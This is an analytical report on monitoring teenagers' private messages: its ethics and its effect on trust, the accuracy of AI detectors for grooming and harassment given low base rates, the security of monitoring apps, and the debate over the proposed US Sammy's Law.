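Teenagers often think they deserve more trust than they get. *Want to Keep Teens Safe Online?* (Bhatia and Luria, 2023) describes a study in which 32 people aged 14 to 21 kept a diary of unwanted messages for three weeks. No one recorded more than seven messages, and seven participants recorded none. All felt they handled their messages well and knew when to ask for help. One checked follow requests by asking the person face to face. These habits are sensible, and they suggest that some adults exaggerate the daily danger. But a group of 32 is far too small to include many victims of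 a rare and serious crime, and a teenager's confidence is poor evidence that they are in control. Dana, for example, probably felt fine about Kit for most of the three weeks.

Rooney thinks trust might survive monitoring if adults are responding to a real risk and involve the children. She suggests that a school could first look at what its pupils do online as a group, discuss any significant danger with them, and consider monitoring individuals only if other approaches have failed and there is evidence that monitoring would help. Most commercial software instead monitors every individual from the first day. Rooney objects most strongly to secret monitoring, because the parent is deceiving the child as well as watching. She also thinks that children who are not trusted may become more secretive, which would defeat the purpose of monitoring them.

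### What people dare to say

The American legal scholar Daniel Solove argued in *A Taxonomy of Privacy* (2006) that surveillance can make people censor themselves, even when nobody punishes them for what they say. The worry for teenagers is that a girl who knows software may report her messages has to treat an adult as a possible reader of every one. She doesn't know exactly what sets off an alert, so she avoids anything that might. The subjects she avoids, such as sex, despair and drugs, may be those she most needs to discuss. If she worries about who else will see a message telling a friend "I hate my life", she may not tell anyone how she feels.

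VoiceBox's essay describes a related effect, in which young people who know they are being watched feel a split between their real selves and the selves they present online. Adolescents try out opinions, jokes and identities, and drop most of them. A 14-year-old whose parents may be reading has reason to try out only the ones they would like.

Some evidence suggests that being watched changes behaviour. Jonathon Penney found in *Chilling Effects* (2016) that views of Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects fell after June 2013, when the world learned how widely American intelligence agencies monitored the internet. But the Wikipedia readers were mostly not teenagers, and government surveillance differs from monitoring by a parent. People also get used to being watched. Hundreds of millions of people write frankly on services whose owners can read every word, and one young person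 told VoiceBox that they had given up worrying about privacy. Others adapt their language. TikTok users began to write "unalive" instead of "kill" to get past the platform's filters and keep discussing the subject. Expecting to be monitored therefore probably changes what some teenagers write, but this evidence does not show that it silences most of them.

Some of the silence that monitoring causes would be welcome. If a boy deletes a threat because he suspects the software will notice it, he has lost nothing worth protecting. But the same system may also deter a girl who wants to write about her despair.

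Parents can't avoid this problem by monitoring in secret. If Dana doesn't know about the app, it won't change what she writes, but her father is deceiving her. Once she finds out, she may feel betrayed and watched, and wonder what else he hasn't told her. Open monitoring is more honest but more likely to inhibit her. The only way to reduce both harms is to monitor less and tell her what is still monitored.

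### Do a teenager's choices count for less?

One reply to all these arguments is that adults may already overrule a teenager about school, bedtime and alcohol, so they may overrule her about her messages too. Her autonomy has not fully formed, and adults may need to protect it before they need to respect it. Steeves and Jones (2010), in *Surveillance and Children*, acknowledge that being a child already means, in a sense, being under surveillance, since parents watch their children to keep them safe and teachers watch them to keep order.

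In *The Child in the Moral Order* (1977), Schrag complained that philosophers put enormous weight on the distinction between adults and children without examining its basis. The debate has improved since then. Bagattini contrasts two positions. Harry Brighouse thinks adults should consult children but need not treat their wishes as decisive, because children usually lack the knowledge and maturity to judge their own interests. Kalle Grill thinks the reasons for respecting a child's choice are the same as for an adult's, though they may carry less weight. Both would let a parent stop Dana from meeting Kit, but Grill thinks something of value is lost when a parent overrules her, even when the parent is right. That seems true, and it gives parents a reason to choose the mildest method that works.

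Tamar Schapiro argues in *What Is a Child?* (1999) that overruling a child is less serious than overruling an adult, because a child does not yet have a settled will to overrule. Adults have more or less settled principles, so when they make a choice, they can speak for themselves, while children are still working out their principles. Schapiro also thinks that children grow out of this condition partly through play, by trying on different selves, and that adults should help them grow out of it.

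This fits many 13-year-olds quite well. A 13-year-old boy may be devoted to one group of friends in March and despise them in May, and if his parents stop him from sending a picture to someone he met last week, they are not overriding a considered view of life. It fits a 17-year-old much less well. By then she may have held the same religious beliefs for years, cared for a sick brother and kept one best friend since primary school. On Schapiro's account, people can become able to govern themselves in some areas of life before others, so a 17-year-old may still need protection from one kind of mistake while having full authority over her friendships. And if children find out who they are by trying out different selves, that is a reason to leave even a 13-year-old some unmonitored conversations in which to do it.

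In *On Becoming an Adult* (2013), Andrew Franklin-Hall accepts that many adolescents can make decisions about as well as adults whom nobody would think of overruling. But he argues that their stage of life also separates them from adults. In his view, adults are already shaping their own lives, while adolescents are still preparing to do so, and therefore adolescents lose less when others interfere.

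Unlike Schapiro's account, this one also covers 17-year-olds. It explains why a state can require a clever teenager to stay at school even if she has excellent reasons for leaving. But it does much less to justify reading her messages, because school prepares her for adult life in a way that having a parent read her messages does not. Her friendships and romances also matter as part of her life now, not merely as practice for later ones.

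Teenagers' immature choices also aren't enough to justify monitoring them. Monitoring lets someone else know about a choice without overruling it, so showing that a teenager's choices count for less doesn't show that her privacy does. A 13-year-old can't vote or sign a lease, but it doesn't follow that adults may read her diary. An argument from immaturity to monitoring needs a link between the two, such as a danger that adults can't prevent unless they know about it.

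For a 13-year-old, that link is often easy to show, because she is less likely to recognise the danger or know what to do about it. For a 17-year-old, a parent should need some reason to think that she in particular is in trouble. Samantha Godwin, whose work Bagattini also discusses, argues that only a demonstrated lack of the relevant abilities, not age alone, can justify paternalism. Applied strictly, her rule would require parents to assess each ability before setting each limit, which no family could manage. But it rightly challenges the idea that monitoring is equally justified for every minor.

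Monitoring can also continue after the reason for it has gone. A VoiceBox contributor describes a friend whose parents installed a location-tracking app while he was at high school and insisted that he keep it at university. When he was 19 and had spent the night at a friend's place, his mother saw that he was not in his dormitory, couldn't reach him at eight in the morning, and called the campus police.

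Bagattini's own proposal concerns power more than age. He borrows from Philip Pettit the idea that people are unfree when someone can interfere in their lives at will, without having to answer for it. On this view, a parent dominates a teenager by monitoring her secretly or without a clear and proportionate aim, but not by monitoring her openly, for a good reason and in a way she can challenge. This explains why a hidden app is objectionable even if it never sends an alert, since the parent can start reading her messages at any time.

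The proposal is less helpful on who would hear a teenager's challenge. Bagattini admits that a feedback form is no real check on power, and suggests that parents allow discussion at home and that states provide independent officials to hear children's complaints. But if Dana and her father have an everyday disagreement about her phone, he is the one who hears her appeal, which is a reason to limit in advance what he can see.

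### The person at the other end

The arguments so far have mostly concerned the teenager being monitored, but monitoring also affects the people who write to them. Suppose Dana's friend Mia, who is also 15, writes to Dana that she has been cutting herself, and the monitoring app on Dana's phone alerts Dana's father. Mia didn't choose to tell him, and she may not know that the app exists.

He may handle it well, perhaps by ringing Mia's mother, who might get her daughter help that Dana could not have arranged. But he knows Mia's family much less well than his own. If Mia is cutting herself because of what her mother's boyfriend does to her, a call to her home could put her in more danger. He has no parental authority over Mia, and even if Dana had willingly agreed to the app, she could not have agreed on Mia's behalf.

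Mia was relying on Dana's judgement, and the app removes it. Anyone who sends a message takes the chance that the recipient will show it to someone else. Dana could have shown this one to her father herself, and perhaps she should have. But then the decision would have been made by someone Mia trusted, who knew her and could talk to her first. If nobody had told Mia about the app, she also could not allow for the risk it created.

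Group chats make the problem much larger. Suppose, for illustration, that one family in ten uses a monitoring app that covers the class chat, and that families decide independently. In a chat of 25 pupils, the chance that no phone has the app is 0.9 to the power of 25, or about 7%. So there is about a 93% chance that software is checking everyone's messages, including those of pupils whose parents chose not to use the app.

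Kit has no such complaint, because a man who lies about his age to get pictures from a girl of 15 can't reasonably demand that she or anyone protecting her keep his messages confidential. But the software has to scan everyone's messages to find his, and nearly all of those people are innocent. Some of the people it flags will be teenagers. If a boy of 14 sends his girlfriend a crude message, her parents may read it, judge his character and tell his school before anyone asks him what happened.

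American courts have faced a similar problem with parents who recorded their children's phone calls. Federal law generally permits a recording if one person on the call consents. In *Pollock v. Pollock* (1998), a federal appeals court accepted that a parent may consent on a child's behalf, without the other caller's agreement, but only if the parent reasonably and in good faith believes the recording is necessary for the child's best interests. An app that scans every message from the day it is installed doesn't require the parent to have such a belief.

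Telling people when they are writing to a monitored phone would partly help. Mia could then wait and talk to Dana in person. But notice is not the same as consent, and Mia could avoid the software in a class chat only by leaving it. The notice would also reveal to the whole class that Dana's parents monitor her, which Dana might mind more than the monitoring.

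## How often is the software right?

The arguments for warning somebody about Kit depend on software being able to tell him apart from an ordinary friend. A single accuracy figure doesn't show whether it can, because a detector can be right about 89% of conversations and still be wrong about most of the ones it flags.

### Who decides what counts as risky

Developers usually build a detector by collecting messages and having people label each one risky or not risky. The software adjusts its internal numbers until its guesses match as many of the labels as possible. Developers then test it on labelled messages it has not processed before, so its measured accuracy is how closely it agrees with the people who labelled those messages.

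With a large language model, the kind of software behind chatbots, a developer can skip most of the training. The developer writes a definition of harassment or grooming, adds a few examples, and instructs the model to apply the definition. But the developer still needs human labels to find out how well the model works.

Labels may come from researchers, moderators applying a company's rules, or young people themselves. In *Sliding into My DMs* (2023), an early study of real private messages, Afsaneh Razi and colleagues collected Instagram data from 150 people aged 13 to 21, who marked the conversations that had made them feel uncomfortable or unsafe. The participants marked 326 of 15,547 private conversations, or about 2.1%, as sexually risky.

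The researchers then trained several kinds of software to find those conversations. Two did best on whole conversations: a convolutional neural network, which detects patterns in short runs of words, and a random forest, which combines the results of many simple decision trees. They scored 0.88 on a measure called AUC, which means that the software would score a randomly chosen risky conversation higher than a randomly chosen safe one 88% of the time. The best score for single messages was 0.85. The most useful clues were the kinds of words people used and the context, including their age, gender and relationship to each other.

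Participants know things that no outsider can, such as whether they welcomed a sexual message. But they can only mark what felt wrong to them. Dana would probably not have marked her first three weeks with Kit, because he was kind to her. Older participants had hindsight, but it wouldn't help with a deception they never discovered.

*From "Fail Fast" to "Mature Safely"* (Ma, Alsoubai and colleagues, 2026) reports the accuracy of the detectors in a safety dashboard for teenagers. On whole conversations, accuracy was 89% for sexual risk but only 68% for cyberbullying. On single messages, it was 87% for sexual risk and 82% for cyberbullying.

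The test behind the 89% was probably much easier than real life. Ma and colleagues also report an F1 score of 90% for it. F1 combines precision, the share of flags that are right, with recall, the share of risky conversations that the software flags. If only 2.1% of the test conversations had been risky, a detector with 89% accuracy could not have had an F1 score above about 28%. Assuming that the F1 score refers to the risky conversations, as it usually does, the two figures are consistent only if roughly half of the test conversations were risky. Hardly any teenager has sexually risky conversations that often. Developers often use balanced data like this because software given almost only harmless examples can do well by never flagging anything.

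### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose a detector checks 10,000 conversations, of which 2.1% are risky, as in Razi's data. That makes 210 risky conversations and 9,790 harmless ones. Suppose also that the detector is right 89% of the time on both kinds. Ma and colleagues give only an overall accuracy, so the equal rates are an assumption, and a real detector may do better on one kind than on the other.

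The detector then catches 187 risky conversations and misses 23. It also wrongly flags about 1,077 harmless ones, or 11% of them. Only 187 of its 1,264 flags are right, so its precision is about 15%.

The general formula is

precision = (r × b) / (r × b + f × (1 − b))

where b is the base rate (the share of conversations that really are risky), r is recall, and f is the share of harmless conversations that the software wrongly flags. The same detector produces very different results as the base rate changes:

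| Base rate | Risky conversations in 10,000 | Caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5,000 | 4,450 | 550 | 89% |
| 10% | 1,000 | 890 | 990 | 47% |
| 2.1% | 210 | 187 | 1,077 | 15% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 9 | 1,099 | 0.8% |

If 2.1% of conversations are risky, the detector would have to wrongly flag only about 1.9% of harmless conversations, instead of 11%, for half its flags to be right. This assumes it would still catch as many risky conversations.

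Razi's participants had about 104 conversations each. For an average participant, this detector would raise about two correct alerts and 11 false ones. A mother who had checked the first ten alerts and found nothing might well ignore the next one.

The 2.1% is a rough guide because it comes from volunteers, some of them adults, and covers any sexual conversation that made them uncomfortable. Grooming by an adult is presumably rarer, which would make precision worse. But a company can raise the base rate by choosing what to check. If it checks only adults who have contacted dozens of children they don't know, a much larger share of those conversations will be dangerous, and the same software will be right much more often. A parent's app can't do this because it checks everything on one child's phone.

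### What newer detectors achieve

Detectors built on large language models are better than older ones, but rare harms are still hard for them to detect accurately. *Context-Aware Detection and Victim-Centered Response Generation for Online Harassment in Private Messaging* (Lu, Ishfaq and colleagues, 2025) tested one, using Meta's Llama 4 Scout, on Instagram messages from 26 people aged 12 to 18, some of whom were at increased risk of suicide. Human labellers had found harassment in 40 of 7,525 messages. The model checked each message using the 50 before it as context, then made a second, more cautious check of everything it had flagged.

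The detector found 24 of the 40 harassing messages and raised 109 false alarms, so only 18% of its flags were right. Its accuracy was 98%, but a program that never flagged anything would have scored 99.5%. Without the second check, it would have raised 156 false alarms. A widely used older program found just 13 of the 40 and raised 135 false alarms. The newer detector's results may overstate how well it works, because the researchers refined their instructions to the model using the same messages on which they tested it.

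*An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox* (Kaushik and Hasan, 2026) tested four language models on public chat from four Roblox games. The researchers recorded about two million messages, divided them into blocks of 50 and labelled 2,000 blocks by hand for the test. The best model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, found 71% of the unsafe blocks, but only 31% of the blocks it flagged were unsafe. The test was hard because Roblox's own filter had already masked some of the most obvious material.

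The researchers then ran the model on the whole collection and reviewed 440 of its most confident flags. This time 73% were right, including 54 of 80 flags for grooming but only 39 of 80 for sexual content. They chose the flags for variety rather than at random, so these figures are rough. Still, they suggest that a service would be right much more often if it acted only on confident flags, though it would miss more real cases.

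Models do better on public comments, partly because there is often more abuse to find. *Moderating Harm* (2025) tested three commercial models on 5,080 comments from YouTube videos that attracted a lot of abuse. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro found 87.5% of the harmful comments, with a precision of 77%. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus found 72%, with a precision of 92%, and wrongly flagged 2.2% of the harmless comments. But more than a quarter of the comments in the test were harmful. On the 10,000 conversations above, where harm is rarer, Claude's precision would fall to 41% with the same recall and rate of false alarms.

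Other software flags far too little. *YouthSafe* (2025) tested Llama Guard 3, a ready-made safety filter from Meta, on excerpts from young people's conversations with chatbots. The filter caught only about 8% of the risky excerpts. It was fairly good at ranking risky excerpts above safe ones, so part of the problem was probably that its threshold for flagging was much too high for young users. A model trained on young people's own chatbot conversations did much better. Parents who rely on chatbot alerts may take the absence of an alert to mean that their child is fine.

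All these models are older than the best ones available in late 2026, which would probably do better. Research on private messages tends to lag behind the newest models, partly because researchers are reluctant to send the messages to an outside company. For this reason, Kaushik and Hasan used only models they could run on their own computers.

### How early a warning can come

A warning about Kit does much more good before Dana sends a picture than after. But an early warning is based on less evidence, so it is more likely to be wrong.

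In *Revisiting Early Detection of Sexual Predators via Turn-level Optimization* (2025), An, Ryu and colleagues trained a detector, built on a smaller, older type of language model, to read a chat one message at a time and decide after each whether to raise a warning. Training rewarded correct warnings, especially early ones, and penalized false alarms. The researchers treated exchanging personal details as harmless because ordinary friends do it too. They counted a warning as correct only if it came on a message in which someone introduced sexual topics or pushed for physical contact in an actual grooming chat.

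On average, the detector raised its warning within the first fifth of a grooming chat. The grooming chats in the test averaged about 2,050 messages, so the warning could come some 400 messages in. Most warnings came after the conversation had turned sexual. Software like this might do nothing during Dana's three weeks of friendly chat and respond only when Kit asked for the second picture. That would still be in time for Dana, but too late for a boy who sends a picture within minutes of the first request.

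The same test shows the effect of the base rate. It contained 69 grooming chats and 11,733 harmless ones. The detector caught 98% of the grooming chats, and 47.5% of its warnings were correct. When the researchers removed most of the harmless chats, leaving ten for every grooming chat, 82% of the same detector's warnings were correct. An older detector tested on the full set caught every grooming chat, but fewer than 5% of its warnings were correct.

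Real conversations would probably be harder to classify. The grooming chats came from sting operations, in which adults pretended to be children. *Evaluating Language Models on Grooming Risk Estimation Using Fuzzy Theory* (2025) points out that real victims write differently from decoys, so a detector trained on stings may work less well on real victims' chats. The harmless chats were also short, averaging 36 messages, while two best friends may exchange thousands. A detector that makes a new decision after every message has more chances to make a mistake in a longer chat.

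Few companies publish figures from services in use. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2025) includes some from Yubo, a social app that detects grooming in text. In 2024, Yubo's moderators took no action on 13% of the cases its software flagged, down from 20% in 2023. That suggests a precision of about 87%, far above most of the research results. Yubo may have set a high threshold for flagging, or grooming may be more common on an app where people go to meet strangers. The figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many cases the software missed, which a company can't easily count if nobody noticed them.

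The report's figures for other companies are not comparable with Yubo's. Google's error rate was 0.54%, but its software matched images against a list of known abuse images, which is much easier than interpreting a conversation. Meta's was 0.12%, but Meta counted a removal as an error only if it restored the item after the user appealed, so wrongful removals that users didn't appeal counted as correct.

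### Jokes, slang and flirting

Many errors arise because the same words mean different things between different people. A teenager who writes "I'm dead" usually means that something is funny. Kaushik and Hasan list "HELP IM DYING" as an example of self-harm or acute distress, but a child could easily write it about a character in a game. Two friends may greet each other with an insult that would be cruel from anyone else. Lu and colleagues' model at first flagged too much slang and joking. A more cautious second check reduced this but may also have missed indirect insults, such as a remark that all of a girl's pictures were hideous.

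People find these judgements hard too. In Lu and colleagues' research, two labellers gave the same answer for 97% of messages, but nearly all of these were obviously harmless. Their Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect, was only 0.11. The labellers of public comments in *Moderating Harm* reached 0.83. Kappa tends to be low when one answer is very rare, so the difference exaggerates how hard the private messages were to judge. But a third person settled the disagreements about those messages, so some of the "correct" answers used to judge the software were one person's opinion.

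Sexual messages are especially difficult to judge, because the same words may be welcome from a girlfriend and frightening from a stranger. Sweigart and colleagues describe research in which young people received sexually explicit messages but did not consider them risky, because friends had sent them for fun. A detector that flags all sexual language would report these messages along with Kit's. But the researchers also worried that getting used to such messages could lead teenagers into danger later.

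Giving the software more context may make it more accurate, but it also reduces privacy. *Harmless to You, Hurtful to Me!* (2025) found that what young people consider toxic depends partly on their age and gender and on where a remark comes from. Language models showed promise in detecting such remarks, especially when given this information. Razi's detectors also depended heavily on age, gender and relationships. To tell teasing from bullying, the software may need months of messages and information about who is dating whom, so a parent who wants fewer false alarms may have to let a company learn more about the child.

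### Who bears the errors

False alarms don't affect everyone equally. Sweigart and colleagues report that existing systems tend to treat any mention of homosexuality as sexually explicit, so they often flag conversations in which young people are supporting each other. A boy who tells a friend that he likes a girl would not set off an alert, but a boy who says he is gay may. If the alert goes to hostile parents, he may lose his home over a harmless message.

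Dialect causes similar errors. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2019), Maarten Sap and colleagues found that people who labelled tweets for training data were more likely to mark African American English as offensive. Software trained on those labels repeated the bias, and was up to twice as likely to label tweets as offensive if Black Americans wrote them. Labellers who knew a tweet was in this dialect were less likely to call it offensive, so better instructions can reduce the bias before training. The software may also be less accurate for teenagers who mix languages, since all three models in *Moderating Harm* had trouble with mixed-language slang.

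This is good evidence of a general problem, but it doesn't show how large it is in current products that check teenagers' messages. The tweets in Sap's study were public, and the software is now old. The research on private messages is too small to settle the question. Lu and colleagues had only 40 harassing messages from 26 people, too few to compare groups reliably. A company with millions of young users could make that comparison if it collected the right information, and a school district could reasonably demand the results before buying the software.

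### What human review can repair

Human review can remove many false alarms. Suppose reviewers check all 1,264 flags from the earlier example and judge 90% of them correctly (an invented figure). They pass on 168 of the 187 real cases and about 108 of the 1,077 false alarms. Precision rises from 15% to 61%.

But review can't catch the 23 risky conversations that the software never flagged. In this example it adds to the misses, because the reviewers wrongly dismiss 19 real cases, which brings the total to 42. The result also depends on the optimistic assumption that the reviewers' mistakes are unrelated to the software's. A joke that the software misclassifies may also mislead a reviewer who doesn't know the teenagers, particularly one who sees only a few lines. And when six out of seven flags are false, a tired reviewer may start to dismiss them by habit.

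In this example, reviewers also have to read parts of more than a thousand harmless conversations. On a very large service, checking every flag may be impossible. Roblox handles 6.1 billion messages a day, so wrongly flagging one in a thousand would produce about six million false alarms daily.

How much error is acceptable depends on who receives the result. Suppose a correct alert does B units of good and a false one does H units of harm. Alerts do more good than harm overall only if precision, the share of alerts that are correct, is above H / (B + H). That threshold is about 5% if a correct alert does 20 times as much good as a false one does harm, and 50% if the two are equal.

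These amounts can't be measured exactly, but they clearly differ between recipients. If the software warns only Dana, she can dismiss a false alarm in a few seconds, so a precision of 15% might be acceptable, provided the warnings don't come so often that she stops reading them. Her father would need higher precision, because a false alarm could start a row or reveal a secret, and he may not believe her explanation. For the police, 15% would be indefensible, since six out of seven alerts could send an officer to question someone who has done nothing wrong.

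## What happens when parents are alerted?

A correct alert about Kit could help Dana or make things worse, depending partly on how much it shows her father. Some tools give parents whole conversations, and others give extracts, topics or only a notice that something may be wrong. mSpy, which can run hidden on a child's phone, lets parents read the child's texts. Bark sends the passage that set off the alert. Meta's *Parents and guardians can see insights about what their teens ask* describes a list of up to ten topics that a teenager has raised with Meta AI in the past seven days. Parents don't see the messages or the replies, and the teenager can see the same list. OpenAI promises to share only what a parent needs to keep the teenager safe.

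Showing parents less protects the teenager's privacy, but it leaves parents to guess more. Meta's "Health and Well-being" topic covers physical health, emotional health, healthcare, and substance use and recovery, and parents see all of these whichever one the teenager asked about. A mother whose son asked about a sprained ankle will therefore see substance use listed. Meta explains this in a note and sensibly suggests that parents go through the list with their teenager, but a frightened parent may not do so.

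How much an alert should show a parent depends on what the parent has to do. A father who learns only that his child's chat resembles grooming will have to ask the child about it, which may be the best thing he could do anyway. But if a girl has told a chatbot that she plans to take her mother's sleeping pills, her mother needs to know about the pills that night.

### Monitoring apps and their security

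Most monitoring apps give control to the parent. In *Parental Control vs. Teen Self-Regulation* (2017), Pamela Wisniewski and colleagues examined 75 Android apps and found that 89% of the features let parents monitor or restrict the teenager, while few helped teenagers manage risks themselves. In *Moving Beyond Parental Control toward Community-based Approaches to Adolescent Online Safety* (2025), Akter, Park and Wisniewski look back on that work and call many of the apps overly restrictive and invasive.

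The apps also collect information that a blackmailer would want. Álvaro Feal and colleagues tested 46 Android parental control apps for *Angel or Devil?* (2020) and found that 11% sent personal data unencrypted and 72% shared data with other companies that their privacy policies did not mention, including advertising and analytics firms. Suzan Ali and colleagues tested a wider range of products for *Betrayed by the Guardian* (2020), including browser extensions and devices that filter a home's internet traffic. Some had flaws that would have let an attacker take over the product or read the child's data.

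These failures have also happened outside laboratories. In 2018, ZDNet reported that TeenSafe, a monitoring app, had left a server open to anyone on the internet. The server held thousands of records, including children's Apple ID addresses and their passwords in plain text.

Companies may have fixed many of the flaws that researchers found in 2020, and some apps are much safer than others. In *Surveillance Disguised as Protection* (2025), Eva-Maria Maier and colleagues compared 20 apps from Google's official store with 20 available only elsewhere. The unofficial apps were more likely to be hidden from the child and to request excessive access to the phone, and half had no privacy policy. Some closely resembled stalkerware, which abusers use to spy on their partners. A parent who wants an app should at least choose one that comes from an official store and is visible to the teenager.

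### Sammy's Law

Social media companies largely decide whether an outside app can connect to a child's account. Sammy's Law, a bill before the US Congress, would take that decision away from the largest companies. The bill is named after Sammy Chapman, who died at 16 after a drug dealer contacted him on social media and delivered pills containing fentanyl to his home.

*Sammy's Law* (2026), a bill in the U.S. Congress, covers platforms with more than 100 million monthly users or more than $1 billion in annual revenue. Each would have to build an interface through which an outside company's safety software could connect to a child's account in real time, if the child or a parent gave permission. The Senate version would go well beyond sending alerts by letting the software manage the child's interactions, content and settings just as the child can.

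The House version of the bill would also limit the safety companies, according to The Lobby News' *Sammy’s Law*. They would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, and pass a security review. They could tell parents only about specified harms, and only as much as a reasonable parent would need to understand the danger. The harms include suicide, eating disorders and sexual abuse, but also academic dishonesty. Cheating on an essay is a poor reason to report on a teenager's private messages, and including it suggests how easily a list of grave dangers can expand to cover things parents would merely like to know.

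Bereaved parents make the case for the bill in *Husted leads bill to protect children on social media* (Office of Sen. Jon Husted, 2026). Rose Bronstein, whose son Nate died after a classmate told him on Snapchat to kill himself, believes an alert would have let her step in. Sam Chapman is sure the software would have saved his son Sammy. Nobody can know that, because the software would have had to recognise the dealer's messages and a parent would have had to see the alert before the pills arrived. But the software might have worked, and these parents have a serious complaint against companies that would not let them try it.

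The senator's office also cites James Woods, who killed himself at 17 after being sexually extorted. According to its summary, the House bill covers children under 17, so it wouldn't have let software monitor his account at the time.

Christopher Gardner and David Inserra of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, like the idea of letting parents choose their own safety tools but not how the bill does it. In *Sammy's Law* (2026), they warn that the kind of interface platforms would have to build is a common source of leaks. Cambridge Analytica used one to harvest data on 87 million Facebook users. The bill would give platforms just 30 days to build theirs once regulators issued guidance. Gardner and Inserra also object that the software would read what a child's friends write, even in encrypted chats.

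Public Knowledge, a group that campaigns on technology policy, opposes the whole approach. The group's *Congress Is Still Getting Kids’ Online Safety Wrong* calls the bill a surveillance system and argues that limiting what parents see doesn't change this, because the software must still scan every message to find the few that matter. The group would rather make platforms redesign their products. Safer design would help many children, but it probably would not have stopped a classmate from sending Nate Bronstein that message.

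The bill has not become law. The House Energy and Commerce Committee voted 36 to 16 to send it to the full House, according to the committee's *Full Committee Markup Recap*. Gardner and Inserra date the vote to 5 March 2026. Three senators introduced their version on 20 March. The House passed a large package of child safety measures in June, but Bernard (2026) does not list Sammy's Law among them in *Bipartisan Smorgasbord of Children’s Online Safety Legislation Passes the House*. Its sponsors were still urging Congress to act in July, according to Knowles (2026) in *Britt pushes bipartisan Sammy’s Law to give parents new online safety tools*. It is also not among the four children's bills in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Commerce Committee Advances Kids Online Safety Legislation*, from August. Unfinished bills lapse when a Congress ends, so the sponsors will have to start again unless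 both chambers pass it by early January 2027.

### How parents find things out

Both sides of this debate assume that monitoring tells parents more about their children. Psychologists used to assume this too. They had repeatedly found that teenagers got into less trouble when their parents knew where they were and whom they were with, so they concluded that parents should monitor them closely.

In *Parental Monitoring* (2000), Håkan Stattin and Margaret Kerr pointed out that most of the research had measured what parents knew rather than what they had done to find out. They asked 703 Swedish 14-year-olds and their parents about three ways parents might learn things: asking questions, setting rules such as having to say where you are going, and hearing from the child without asking. The third, which researchers call disclosure, had the strongest link both with what parents knew and with children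 staying out of trouble.

A survey taken at one time can't show what causes what. A boy who shoplifts has good reason to hide it from his mother, so trouble may reduce disclosure, rather than disclosure reducing trouble. Kerr, Stattin and William Burk therefore followed 938 Swedish teenagers and their parents for two years in *A Reinterpretation of Parental Monitoring in Longitudinal Perspective* (2010). Teenagers' disclosure at the start predicted what parents knew later, but parents' questions and rules did not.

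Prying may even leave parents knowing less about their children. *I Still Haven't Found What I'm Looking For* (2013), by Skyler Hawk and colleagues, followed 497 Dutch teenagers, aged about 13 at the start, and both their parents for three years. When teenagers felt that their parents invaded their privacy, both mothers and fathers reported knowing less about them a year later. For mothers, the researchers traced part of the link to the teenagers becoming more secretive.

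This is the best evidence that intrusive monitoring can leave parents knowing less, because the researchers measured the prying before the parents' knowledge declined. But they didn't randomly assign parents to pry. A girl who has started seeing an older boy may become evasive, which makes her mother suspicious enough to pry. If the girl then hides more as the relationship becomes serious, her mother would know less a year later even if the prying had no effect. The researchers also measured how intrusive parents seemed to their teenagers, not whether the parents used software. A teenager who had agreed to narrow alerts about grooming might not find them intrusive.

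The same problem makes simple comparisons between monitored and unmonitored teenagers nearly useless. Suppose 20 of 100 families have a teenager in serious trouble, and 60% of those families install a monitoring app because the parents are worried, compared with 20% of the other families. Twelve of the 28 monitored teenagers (43%) would then be in trouble, compared with eight of the 72 unmonitored teenagers (11%). The monitored teenagers would be almost four times as likely to be in trouble, even if the app had no effect on any of them.

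Arup Ghosh and colleagues surveyed 215 pairs of parents and teenagers for *A Matter of Control or Safety?* (2018). Teenagers whose parents used monitoring apps faced more risks online. In the teenagers' answers, those who had been victims online or had trouble with other young people were also more likely to have a parent who monitored them. The apps may have failed to protect them, or their parents may have installed the apps because something had already gone wrong.

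For *Safety vs. Surveillance* (2018), Ghosh and colleagues also analysed 736 reviews that children had written about 37 such apps on Google's app store. The reviewers gave their ages as 8 to 19, so some were too young or too old to count as teenagers here. Children gave the app one star, the lowest rating, in 76% of the reviews. Many complained that it invaded their privacy or stopped them from doing harmless things, and that it had damaged their relationship with their parents. A few were grateful for protection or for help with their own bad habits.

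Children who hate an app are surely much more likely to review it than children who have forgotten it is there. A bad review also doesn't prove that an app failed, since teenagers dislike many things that keep them safe. But the complaints matter if parents depend mostly on what their children tell them, because a teenager who thinks her parents are spying on her has less reason to tell them anything.

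### The evidence in favour of monitoring

Other findings support parental monitoring. For *The Protective Effects of Parental Monitoring and Internet Restriction* (2015), Atika Khurana and colleagues surveyed 629 American parents and their children aged 12 to 17. Teenagers who reported more monitoring suffered less online harassment, and this link was far stronger than the one between harassment and restrictions on internet use. Since worried parents monitor more, one might have expected the opposite. But this was also a single survey, and children who get on well with their parents may both notice more parental attention and meet less harassment.

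William Pelham and colleagues surveyed about 4,500 Americans aged 11 to 15 for *How Does Parental Monitoring Reduce Adolescent Substance Use?* (2025). Some said they had passed up a chance to drink or take drugs because they thought their parents would find out. This deterrent works for things that teenagers choose to do and know are forbidden. It would do little to protect Dana, who doesn't know that Kit is dangerous.

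A randomised trial gives better evidence about cause, because worried parents are no more likely than others to be assigned help. In *The Family Check-Up With High-Risk Young Adolescents* (2003), Thomas Dishion and colleagues offered some families a short programme in which a professional reviewed their parenting with them. Those parents kept up their monitoring as their children grew older, and their children used fewer drugs. The researchers found that the difference in monitoring helped to explain the difference in drug use. But a professional had coached these parents in person to pay attention to their children, which is very different from receiving alerts from an app.

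The strongest evidence concerns suicide. For *Parent-Adolescent Agreement About Adolescents' Suicidal Thoughts* (2019), Jason Jones and colleagues interviewed 5,137 Americans aged 11 to 17, each with a parent. Half the parents of those who had thought about killing themselves did not know. Disclosure may be the best source of parents' knowledge in general, but it often fails for suicidal thoughts. Parents who don't know about the danger can't respond by locking away pills or a gun, or by finding a therapist.

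None of this research tested alerts from software. The parents in Stattin and Kerr's study could learn little by asking because their children could refuse to answer or lie. Software doesn't depend on the teenager's answers, so it can alert parents to things they couldn't learn by asking. Research on questions and rules therefore can't show that alerts are useless.

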